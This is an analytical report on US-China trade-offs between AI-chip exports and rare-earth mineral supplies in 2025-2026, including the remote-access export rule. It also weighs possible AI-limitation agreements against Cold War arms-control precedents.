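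The rare-earth controls of April 2025 were instead a response to tariffs. Two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Later that month, Washington required a licence for Nvidia's H20, which stopped sales of the chip to China.

American officials have given conflicting accounts of how these restrictions eased. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that Washington was not offering chips in return for rare earths. In July, Washington said it would license the H20 after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then tied the decision to the agreement on magnets, and Bessent called the H20 controls a negotiating chip. The timing fits Lutnick's account, because Chinese magnet exports had started to recover in June. But neither government published terms that exchanged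 H20 licenses for magnets.

If it was a swap, China bought few of the H20 chips it gained access to. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China, but Chinese regulators questioned the chip's security and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

McGuire calls the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips, since China was so short of compute that even H20s would have helped. The only other explanation he considers is that Beijing didn't realise how short of chips it was. But Beijing may have accepted a shortage now to guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

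Both sides escalated again that autumn. In late September Washington extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. In October China announced much broader rare-earth controls, which also covered products made abroad. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, then met President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

China agreed to suspend the October controls for a year and to buy American soybeans. Washington agreed to suspend the new blacklist rule for a year and cut some tariffs. China also suspended its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. The White House's list of terms didn't include sales of AI chips. Trump said he and Xi had discussed chips, but not Blackwell, Nvidia's best at the time.

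So each government paused a restriction that was only weeks old in exchange for the other doing the same. China still kept considerable control over minerals, because its licensing rules from April 2025 and its ban on exports to American military users remained in place.

### The H200 chips that mostly stayed in Hong Kong

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after Busan, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. This was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20, because the H200 has more than six times the processing power. McGuire notes that the H200 also contains a type of memory that Washington doesn't let companies sell to China separately.

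In January 2026, the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), published the terms for exporting Nvidia's H200 chips to China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. BIS had previously refused these exports by default, but would now consider each application individually. Nvidia could send China at most half as many H200s as it had shipped to customers in the United States, and had to show that the exports wouldn't delay American orders. Buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test a sample of each shipment in the United States.

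The H200s therefore travelled from Taiwan to China through the United States, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff on them. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why Washington charged an import tariff instead.

Washington approved sales of Nvidia AI chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. But Beijing restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Several large Chinese internet companies received about 10,000 H200 chips each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong without Beijing's approval to enter the mainland.

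Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At the server prices in ChinaTalk's cost comparison, that would buy roughly 43,000 to 60,000 chips, or more if Nvidia charged less for chips sold without servers. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are a far larger supply. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so those chips equal about two-thirds of the total compute that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

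On 17 November Nvidia said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips in Hong Kong have already reached China. Beijing could admit them to the mainland later even if Nvidia ships no more.

The published terms of the H200 decision did not require minerals in return. AsiaOne reports that the decision followed the Busan summit and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Washington may have hoped the decision would help preserve the truce, but its public demand was for a share of the money from the sales.

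### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the first two meetings produced new bodies to manage trade and investment, a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, and a promise to communicate better about AI risks. China also pledged to buy Boeing aircraft.

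Both governments added smaller restrictions between the summits. On 31 May BIS issued *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The requirement dated from 2023, but China's commerce ministry objected to the guidance as an abuse of export controls, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls* (2026).

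In August China tightened controls on drone parts and took action against several American companies in response to measures by two other American agencies. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) reports that the ministry called its response "generally restrained" and threatened to do more if Washington went further.

Bessent announced on 23 September that the truce, due to expire on 10 November, would continue until 10 January 2027. He said the extra time would show whether the two sides could reach a "bigger deal", according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He also said China was keeping its promise to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm products. Under the truce, the United States suspends certain tariffs and restrictions while China maintains rare-earth supplies, according to Prokerala's *US, China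 extend trade truce to January 10 ahead of Trump-Xi meet* (2026), which cites The New York Times.

The September summit also covered Chinese purchases of American goods. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reports plans for an agriculture working group and a deal on imports of American coal in 2027 and 2028. Food and fuel are easier to trade than advanced chips because neither side fears they will strengthen the other's military.

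### What the remote-access rule does

The most important new restriction came just before the Shenzhen summit. On 16 November BIS filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule to limit how much American compute Chinese companies can rent abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule took limited steps to restrict such rentals, but the Trump administration suspended it before it took effect. The House of Representatives has also twice passed the Remote Access Security Act, which stalled in the Senate the first time.

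The bill is meant to settle whether the government can restrict the rental of chips over the internet. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* explains that existing law clearly lets the government restrict a chip's sale but may not let it restrict its rental. The new rule works around this by controlling the supply of chips to the data centres that rent them out.

A company now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre abroad that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. The rule also covers customers from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. It applies according to where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

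BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, or less than 1 percent of the compute at Huawei's data centre in Horinger.

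Providers can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among data centres that operate as one system, because BIS adds their compute together. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad. To keep all of it without a licence, they would have to spread it over more than 1,300 separate data centres.

The rule has one large exemption, for commercial recommender systems such as those that choose posts on social media or products in online shops. This could help ByteDance, which needs a lot of compute to recommend videos on TikTok. It may also make the rule harder to enforce, because chips used to recommend videos can also train AI models.

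Another part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which BIS considers likely routes for smuggling. American-owned companies are exempt if the required reports are filed, but they still need a licence for a data centre that rents significant compute to Chinese customers. The rule also gives chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show that a customer's chips are not restricted AI chips.

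The rule took effect on 19 November. But providers that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Rule takes effect |
| 10 January 2027 | Truce expires |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments on the rule close |
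| 17 February 2027 | 90 days end for existing providers |

BIS can still revise the rule after receiving comments. Morrison Foerster says the threshold and how BIS combines data centres are key issues that companies may want to comment on. It also considers some of the rule's claims about the legal status of past rental arrangements open to dispute.

### Why China didn't retaliate

China first responded on 17 November, when its commerce ministry said the rule departed from the two presidents' consensus and threatened countermeasures if Washington insisted on it, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

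Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports that the meetings produced no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. The published agreements concerned energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026).

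On 24 November, China extended its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 10 January, when the rest of the truce expires. The pause was due to end on 27 November, so China could have retaliated by letting it lapse, without announcing anything new. Soon after the extension, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets.

The mineral extension came a day after Nvidia reinstated Huang, who had resigned on 12 November over reports of a relationship with a Chinese businesswoman suspected of spying. Beijing rejected the spying allegations. Trump had pressed for Huang's return, and Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that the Chinese saw the reinstatement as a "huge victory" because it showed that Trump believed in selling them technology. The newspaper found no evidence linking the reinstatement to the extension or the Boeing order. Zhao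 Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and was not rewarding Huang's return.

China also had reasons to wait. The rule's effect depends on enforcement, which had barely begun. Xi faces a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027 and probably wants stable relations with Washington until then. Reimposing the ban would have encouraged American companies to find other suppliers. The extension, which lasted less than seven weeks, is therefore weak evidence that China accepts the rule.

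### The case for selling chips

Supporters make three main arguments: American companies earn money, China stays dependent on American technology, and Washington gets minerals in return.

The licensed sales to China are significant but not essential to Nvidia. They came to $2.4 billion, about 4 percent of the roughly $59 billion that Nvidia's 2026 chips are worth each quarter at the price Epoch AI assumes. Before the export controls, China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue, which suggests how much the company could gain if both governments allowed unrestricted sales. If the 25 percent tariff applied to the full sale price, the US government would have collected about $600 million from the licensed sales.

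The argument about dependence matters more strategically. Lutnick said in 2025 that Washington wanted Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If Chinese developers write their software for Nvidia chips, Huawei will find it harder to win customers and fund better chips.

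Chinese developers prefer Nvidia chips, but their government has repeatedly limited purchases. Chinese state-backed media responded to the latest American controls with new calls for self-reliance, according to *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026). Selling more chips won't create lasting dependence if Beijing lets in only enough to cover a shortage while Huawei catches up.

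The evidence is mixed on how much US chip policy affects China's mineral exports. China's 2024 ban on mineral exports followed tighter chip controls, and in July 2025 American officials linked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to magnet supplies, which suggests that chip policy can affect mineral supplies. But in November 2026 China extended its pause on mineral export controls even though Washington had tightened chip controls and Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s. This suggests China also values other parts of the truce, such as lower tariffs.

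### The case against selling chips

Opponents argue that compute is the main American advantage, so selling chips gives away what Washington most needs to keep. McGuire considered a scenario in which Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026 and Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance divided them equally. Any of the four that put its 750,000 chips in one data centre would have a facility nearly three times as powerful as the largest operating in December 2025.

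McGuire also warned that Chinese cloud companies could use the chips to compete abroad. At the time, he found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a data centre outside China with a large cluster of AI chips.

But the January rule would probably have kept exports well below three million. Under the 50 percent cap, Nvidia would have had to ship six million H200s to American customers before it could export that many. McGuire's figures imply that Nvidia made about 900,000 chips of the H200's generation in 2025 and no more than about 2.3 million in 2024. Even if all of these had been H200s for American customers, the cap would have been about 1.6 million.

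That would still have been almost twice what Huawei is expected to make in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the H200 policy helps China develop better frontier models and creates new enforcement problems. A laboratory can check a chip's speed before export, but it can't determine who will use the chip a year later.

So far, Beijing has limited the damage that opponents of the sales feared. Roughly 60,000 H200s would be about 2 percent of the three million in McGuire's scenario. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would matter much more, especially if one or two companies got most of them. The case for selling therefore weakens as the chips get better and the shipments get larger. But small sales earn less money and give Washington less to bargain with.

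### How the record compares with bargaining theory

The pauses meet the conditions for a lasting trade better than the chip sales do. Either government can restore its restrictions if the other breaks the deal, so neither has to trust the other for long. Each can also see fairly quickly whether minerals and soybeans are arriving. But the pauses create nothing new, since China only gets relief from American restrictions and the United States only gets minerals it could buy freely before 2024.

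Washington approved sales of H20 and H200 chips to China, but Beijing limited purchases of both. McGuire believes Beijing limited the H20 to get better chips. If so, the tactic seems to have worked, because Washington offered the H200 next. But when Beijing limited the H200 too, Washington tightened its rules instead of offering Blackwell chips.

Both governments are still trying to end their dependence on each other. Washington is supporting new gallium and magnet plants, and Beijing is protecting demand for Chinese chips. If the American plants open before Huawei catches up with Nvidia, short extensions of the truce will suit Washington better than Beijing.

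The condition that failed most clearly in November was that each government must be able to bind its own agencies. When BIS announced the remote-access rule, it said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Bessent, who heads the Treasury, had announced the truce extension less than two months earlier. CBS News' *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026) reports that Trump's cabinet was divided over how to handle advanced chips reaching China.

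Chinese officials see these divisions as a cause of the new controls, according to the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). If they are right, Beijing has good reason to stay close to Trump, who might restrain his officials. But it also has reason to doubt his promises, since the rule came out three days before he met Xi.

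Congress could make those promises even harder to keep. Members of both parties objected to Huang's return and called for the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop legally exported chips from being diverted to China, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). The act is one of several bills that would tighten controls on technology exports. Democrats won control of Congress in November, and analysts in *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) expect the new Congress to seek tighter chip controls while the White House tries to keep relations with Beijing steady.

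Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. The truce expires on 10 January, more than five weeks before existing cloud providers must get licences. Beijing must therefore decide whether to renew the truce before it knows how strictly Washington will enforce the licensing rule.

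## Could different strengths support an agreement to limit AI?

Different strengths could support an agreement if each government accepted a limit in the area where it leads. A single limit on both is harder to agree on because it would constrain one side first. Equal caps on compute, training runs or data-centre power would constrain the United States first, while an equal cap on robots would constrain China first. So far, the two governments have agreed only to discuss AI risks, set up a channel for reporting incidents and keep humans involved in military decisions.

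An agreement to limit AI would be harder to verify than a trade of American chips for Chinese minerals. In a trade, each side receives something it can use, and buyers can check whether the goods have arrived. If both countries limit their own AI work, each benefits only because its rival is doing less, and neither government can easily tell whether the other has refrained from training a model.

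### What would each kind of cap cost?

| Equal cap on | Binds first | Who would still have an advantage at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | United States | Neither, once China caught up |
| Size of training runs | United States | United States, in running models |
| Data-centre power | United States | United States, because its chips are more efficient |
| Industrial robots | China | China, in making robots and their parts |

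The effect of a compute cap depends on how negotiators set it. At the end of 2025, the five largest American owners of AI compute had about 14 million H100-equivalents, and data centres in China had about 2 million. The table applies three possible rules to those stocks.

| Rule | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze both | Keeps 14 million | Keeps 2 million | 7 to 1 |
| Halve both | Loses 7 million | Loses 1 million | 7 to 1 |
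| Cap both at 10 million | Loses 4 million | Can add 8 million | 1 to 1 in the end |

Under a freeze, the United States would forgo far more chips than China, because Nvidia makes so many more than Huawei. But a freeze would also end any chance of China catching up, so Beijing would probably refuse it. Washington would probably refuse an equal cap. The American stock of chips has grown a great deal since 2025, so a cap of 10 million would now require the United States to give up much more than 4 million. China probably wouldn't reach that cap before 2030 without many more foreign chips.

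A cap on training runs would limit the number of operations a developer can use to train one model. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations and each H100-equivalent sustained 400 trillion operations a second, Colossus 2 in Memphis could reach it in about 26 days, while Huawei's data centre at Horinger would need almost a year. American companies would lose much of their lead in models, since Chinese developers could keep improving until they reached the cap too. The United States would still have more chips for running models. In the models of an AI race, a smaller gap can also increase the temptation to cut corners, so the two sides would need reliable inspections.

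A much lower limit would bind both countries at once. A 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Horinger could reach that limit in about nine hours, and DeepSeek used roughly three times as many operations to train V3 in 2024.

A cap on power would constrain the United States first but could hurt China more in the long run, because China could no longer make up for inefficient chips with extra electricity. Ten gigawatts of computing equipment would provide 11.8 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's efficiency, 4.8 million at Horinger's, and only 2.7 million at the efficiency Epoch AI expects of Horinger's next building. The American advantage would grow as Nvidia's chips became more efficient.

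A cap on robots is the clearest case in which China would give up more than the United States. China had about 2 million industrial robots in 2024. At its current pace, the United States would need about 40 years to reach that number, even if none of its robots wore out. But few of these machines use modern AI, so capping them would greatly reduce China's production and do little to limit AI. A cap on autonomous weapons would make more sense, but both countries keep secret how many they have, and a software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one.

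The two sides could also accept different caps. Washington might limit the largest training runs while Beijing limited autonomous weapons, so that each accepted limits in an area where it is strong or could expand quickly. They would then have to decide how many drones are worth one training run. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem with nuclear forces.

### How did arms control deal with unequal forces?

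| Agreement | What the figures count | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Missile launchers allowed | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Vladivostok (1974) | Missile launchers and bombers allowed | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Missiles destroyed | 846 | 1,846 |

The SALT I Interim Agreement froze the construction of land-based intercontinental missile launchers. By American estimates, the United States had 1,054 and the Soviet Union 1,618, including those under construction. A protocol allowed up to 710 launchers on American submarines and 950 on Soviet ones, but each side had to retire older launchers to reach those numbers, so the totals in the table are lower than the sums of the land and submarine figures.

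Washington could accept fewer missile launchers than Moscow in the 1972 SALT I agreement because the agreement didn't limit warheads or bombers, and the United States led in both. It had about 5,700 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 2,500 and more than three times as many long-range bombers. An AI agreement could likewise allow one side more of one input if the other side led in another. But after SALT I, both superpowers kept adding warheads, partly by fitting several to each missile.

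A limit on the number of AI chips would have the same weakness. A faster chip would count the same as a slower one, just as a launcher with several warheads counted the same as a launcher with one. If each country could have the same number of chips, the United States would have far more computing power because its chips are faster.

Many American senators objected to the unequal numbers in SALT I. Senator Henry Jackson won an amendment asking the president to ensure that a future treaty would not set American levels "inferior to the limits provided for the Soviet Union". Voters can compare two numbers more easily than they can judge whether a lead in warheads makes up for a shortage of launchers. Jackson's objection suggests that an unequal AI agreement could be hard to defend at home even if it were fair overall.

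In November 1974 President Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok on equal limits on their long-range nuclear forces. Each side could have up to 2,400 launchers and bombers, of which up to 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. The joint statement left out the numbers, which Ford announced a week later.

Equal limits still required one side to cut more than the other. The data attached to the 1979 SALT II treaty, which built on the Vladivostok accord, listed 2,283 American launchers and bombers and 2,504 Soviet ones. Under the equal limit of 2,400, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 104, while the United States could have added 117, but the US Senate never approved the treaty. With an equal cap on compute, the United States would have to make the cuts, while China could grow.

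The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty avoided weighing one force against another by banning ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, so both sides had to reach zero. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,000 more missiles than the United States by 1991. It accepted this partly because the American missiles in Europe could reach its territory, while the Soviet missiles of this type couldn't reach most of the United States. The treaty also left out missiles launched from ships and aircraft, in which the United States was strong.

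The INF Treaty suggests that governments can accept unequal cuts when both want to eliminate a whole category. Neither Washington nor Beijing would reduce its AI chips to zero, but both might ban a specific use, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. The treaty also allowed each side to station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. Similar inspections would be harder to arrange for a ban on how software is used, because software doesn't have to be physically shipped from a site that inspectors can watch.

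### Why is AI harder to limit than missiles?

AI changes much faster than missile forces did. SALT I was meant to last five years. If world production of AI compute kept growing at its recent pace, it would increase almost 100-fold in that time, so a cap that seemed generous at first could soon be severe. A cap on training runs would instead become looser over time, because better algorithms would let developers build more capable models without exceeding it.

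Unlike missile launchers, the chips used to train AI models also have civilian uses, such as recommending videos, helping doctors and running factories. A strict compute cap would burden many people who have nothing to do with the rivalry. If negotiators exempted civilian work, companies could disguise training runs as exempt work.

Most of the chips belong to companies. The Pentagon could retire its own missiles, but Congress would have to pass laws to limit Google's or Microsoft's data centres, and the companies could sue or move work abroad. Beijing has more control over Chinese companies, but they also rent chips in other countries. An agreement would therefore have to cover Malaysia and other countries with data centres.

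Under SALT I, each side checked the other by its own technical means, including satellites that could count missile silos. Satellites can also find large data centres and estimate their power use, which makes a power cap the easiest of the compute-related limits to verify, but they can't see what the chips are calculating. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes having chips save occasional snapshots of a model during training. Inspectors could then check whether snapshots from a sample of chips matched the developer's account of its training runs. This would work only if inspectors knew where the chips were, but smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands into China without records.

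AI models are also harder to control than missiles because they can be copied, and a government can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Rendall and colleagues note that very capable AI could eventually help with enforcement by monitoring arms-control agreements and helping countries make binding commitments. They also point out that current assessments of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, which would make it hard to base a limit on what a model can do.

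### Could Washington offer chips in return for limits?

Several published proposals would make access to chips depend on accepting rules. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with other countries and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

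Nuclear assistance also shows the main risk. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful use. India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. Chips would be similarly hard to take back if China broke its promise after delivery.

Building the limits into the chips could reduce this risk. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) studies two designs that could let companies export chips that American rules would otherwise restrict. In one, a chip needs a regularly renewed licence to keep working. In the other, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of chips, so a buyer can't combine many small purchases into one large training cluster.

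Beijing would probably distrust both designs. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches and argued that adding them would give hackers a way in. A Chinese company would also take a risk by building its business on chips that Washington could stop licensing during a crisis over Taiwan.

American critics could object that Washington would be making concessions for restraint that export controls already impose. A cap of 10²⁷ operations barely restricts China as long as its largest known sites would need many months to reach it. Selling China chips would make the cap a real limit, but would also give China the computing power to break it. If one company connected the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, it could reach 10²⁷ operations in about 48 days.

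Chips are also a poor reward if Beijing doesn't want them, and it has restricted purchases of both the H20 and the H200. Washington might have to offer better chips, but American opposition to selling those is strongest.

Rented compute would be safer to offer, because Washington could license rentals only to Chinese customers that accepted inspections and followed the rules. But Chinese companies rent only about a third of the compute available to them, so inspectors would need access to data centres in China to check the rest.

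China could offer minerals in return for American limits, but Washington might doubt that it would deliver the minerals. A CSIS analysis described in IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump's China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) found that American imports of restricted rare-earth compounds and metals from China averaged 19.3 tonnes a month between November 2025 and September 2026, down from 76.8 tonnes before the April 2025 restrictions. Imports were about 75 percent lower for most of the first year of the truce. Lower demand or new suppliers might explain part of the fall, but American officials would have reason to ask for guaranteed quantities.

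### What have the two governments agreed about AI risk?

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

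On 20 September Bessent proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. He described a communication channel, not a treaty. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that US officials also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject China has most consistently wanted to reopen.

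The two presidents approved the incident channel and a regular AI dialogue at their Washington summit later that week. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. In November Bessent outlined plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

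In Shenzhen on 19 November, the two sides pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account reported by China Money Network. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi calling for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but doesn't mention military decisions.

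If the agreement is as Bessent described it, it goes further than the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons. It limits how armed forces use AI, not how much compute or how many weapons either country has, so neither has to give up an input in which it leads. But it is hard to verify, and the word "major" could exclude a single drone strike. A country that is losing ground may also find such a promise harder to keep. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states, and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch.

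None of the published terms ties these promises to chips or minerals. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), China's list of results from the Washington summit, puts the AI dialogue and the trade agreements under separate headings. Bessent likewise said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition. The two sides pledged more cooperation on AI despite the remote-access rule, which was announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

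AI and trade are more closely linked in the negotiations than in the results. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the year's first AI dialogue took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led those talks, so the same officials could link AI limits to chips or minerals if their presidents wanted them to. Before Shenzhen, some American supporters of a tougher policy feared that Trump would bargain with the new chip restrictions, though IANS notes that this doesn't show he intended to.

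Keeping AI talks separate from trade talks protects the incident channel from trade disputes, so the two governments could still use it if an AI system caused an emergency while they were arguing over chips. But it also means that neither can offer the other anything in return for accepting a limit that puts it at a disadvantage. Separate talks may be enough for an agreement to share test methods or warnings, which would benefit both sides, but probably not for a cap that would make one of them give up part of its lead.
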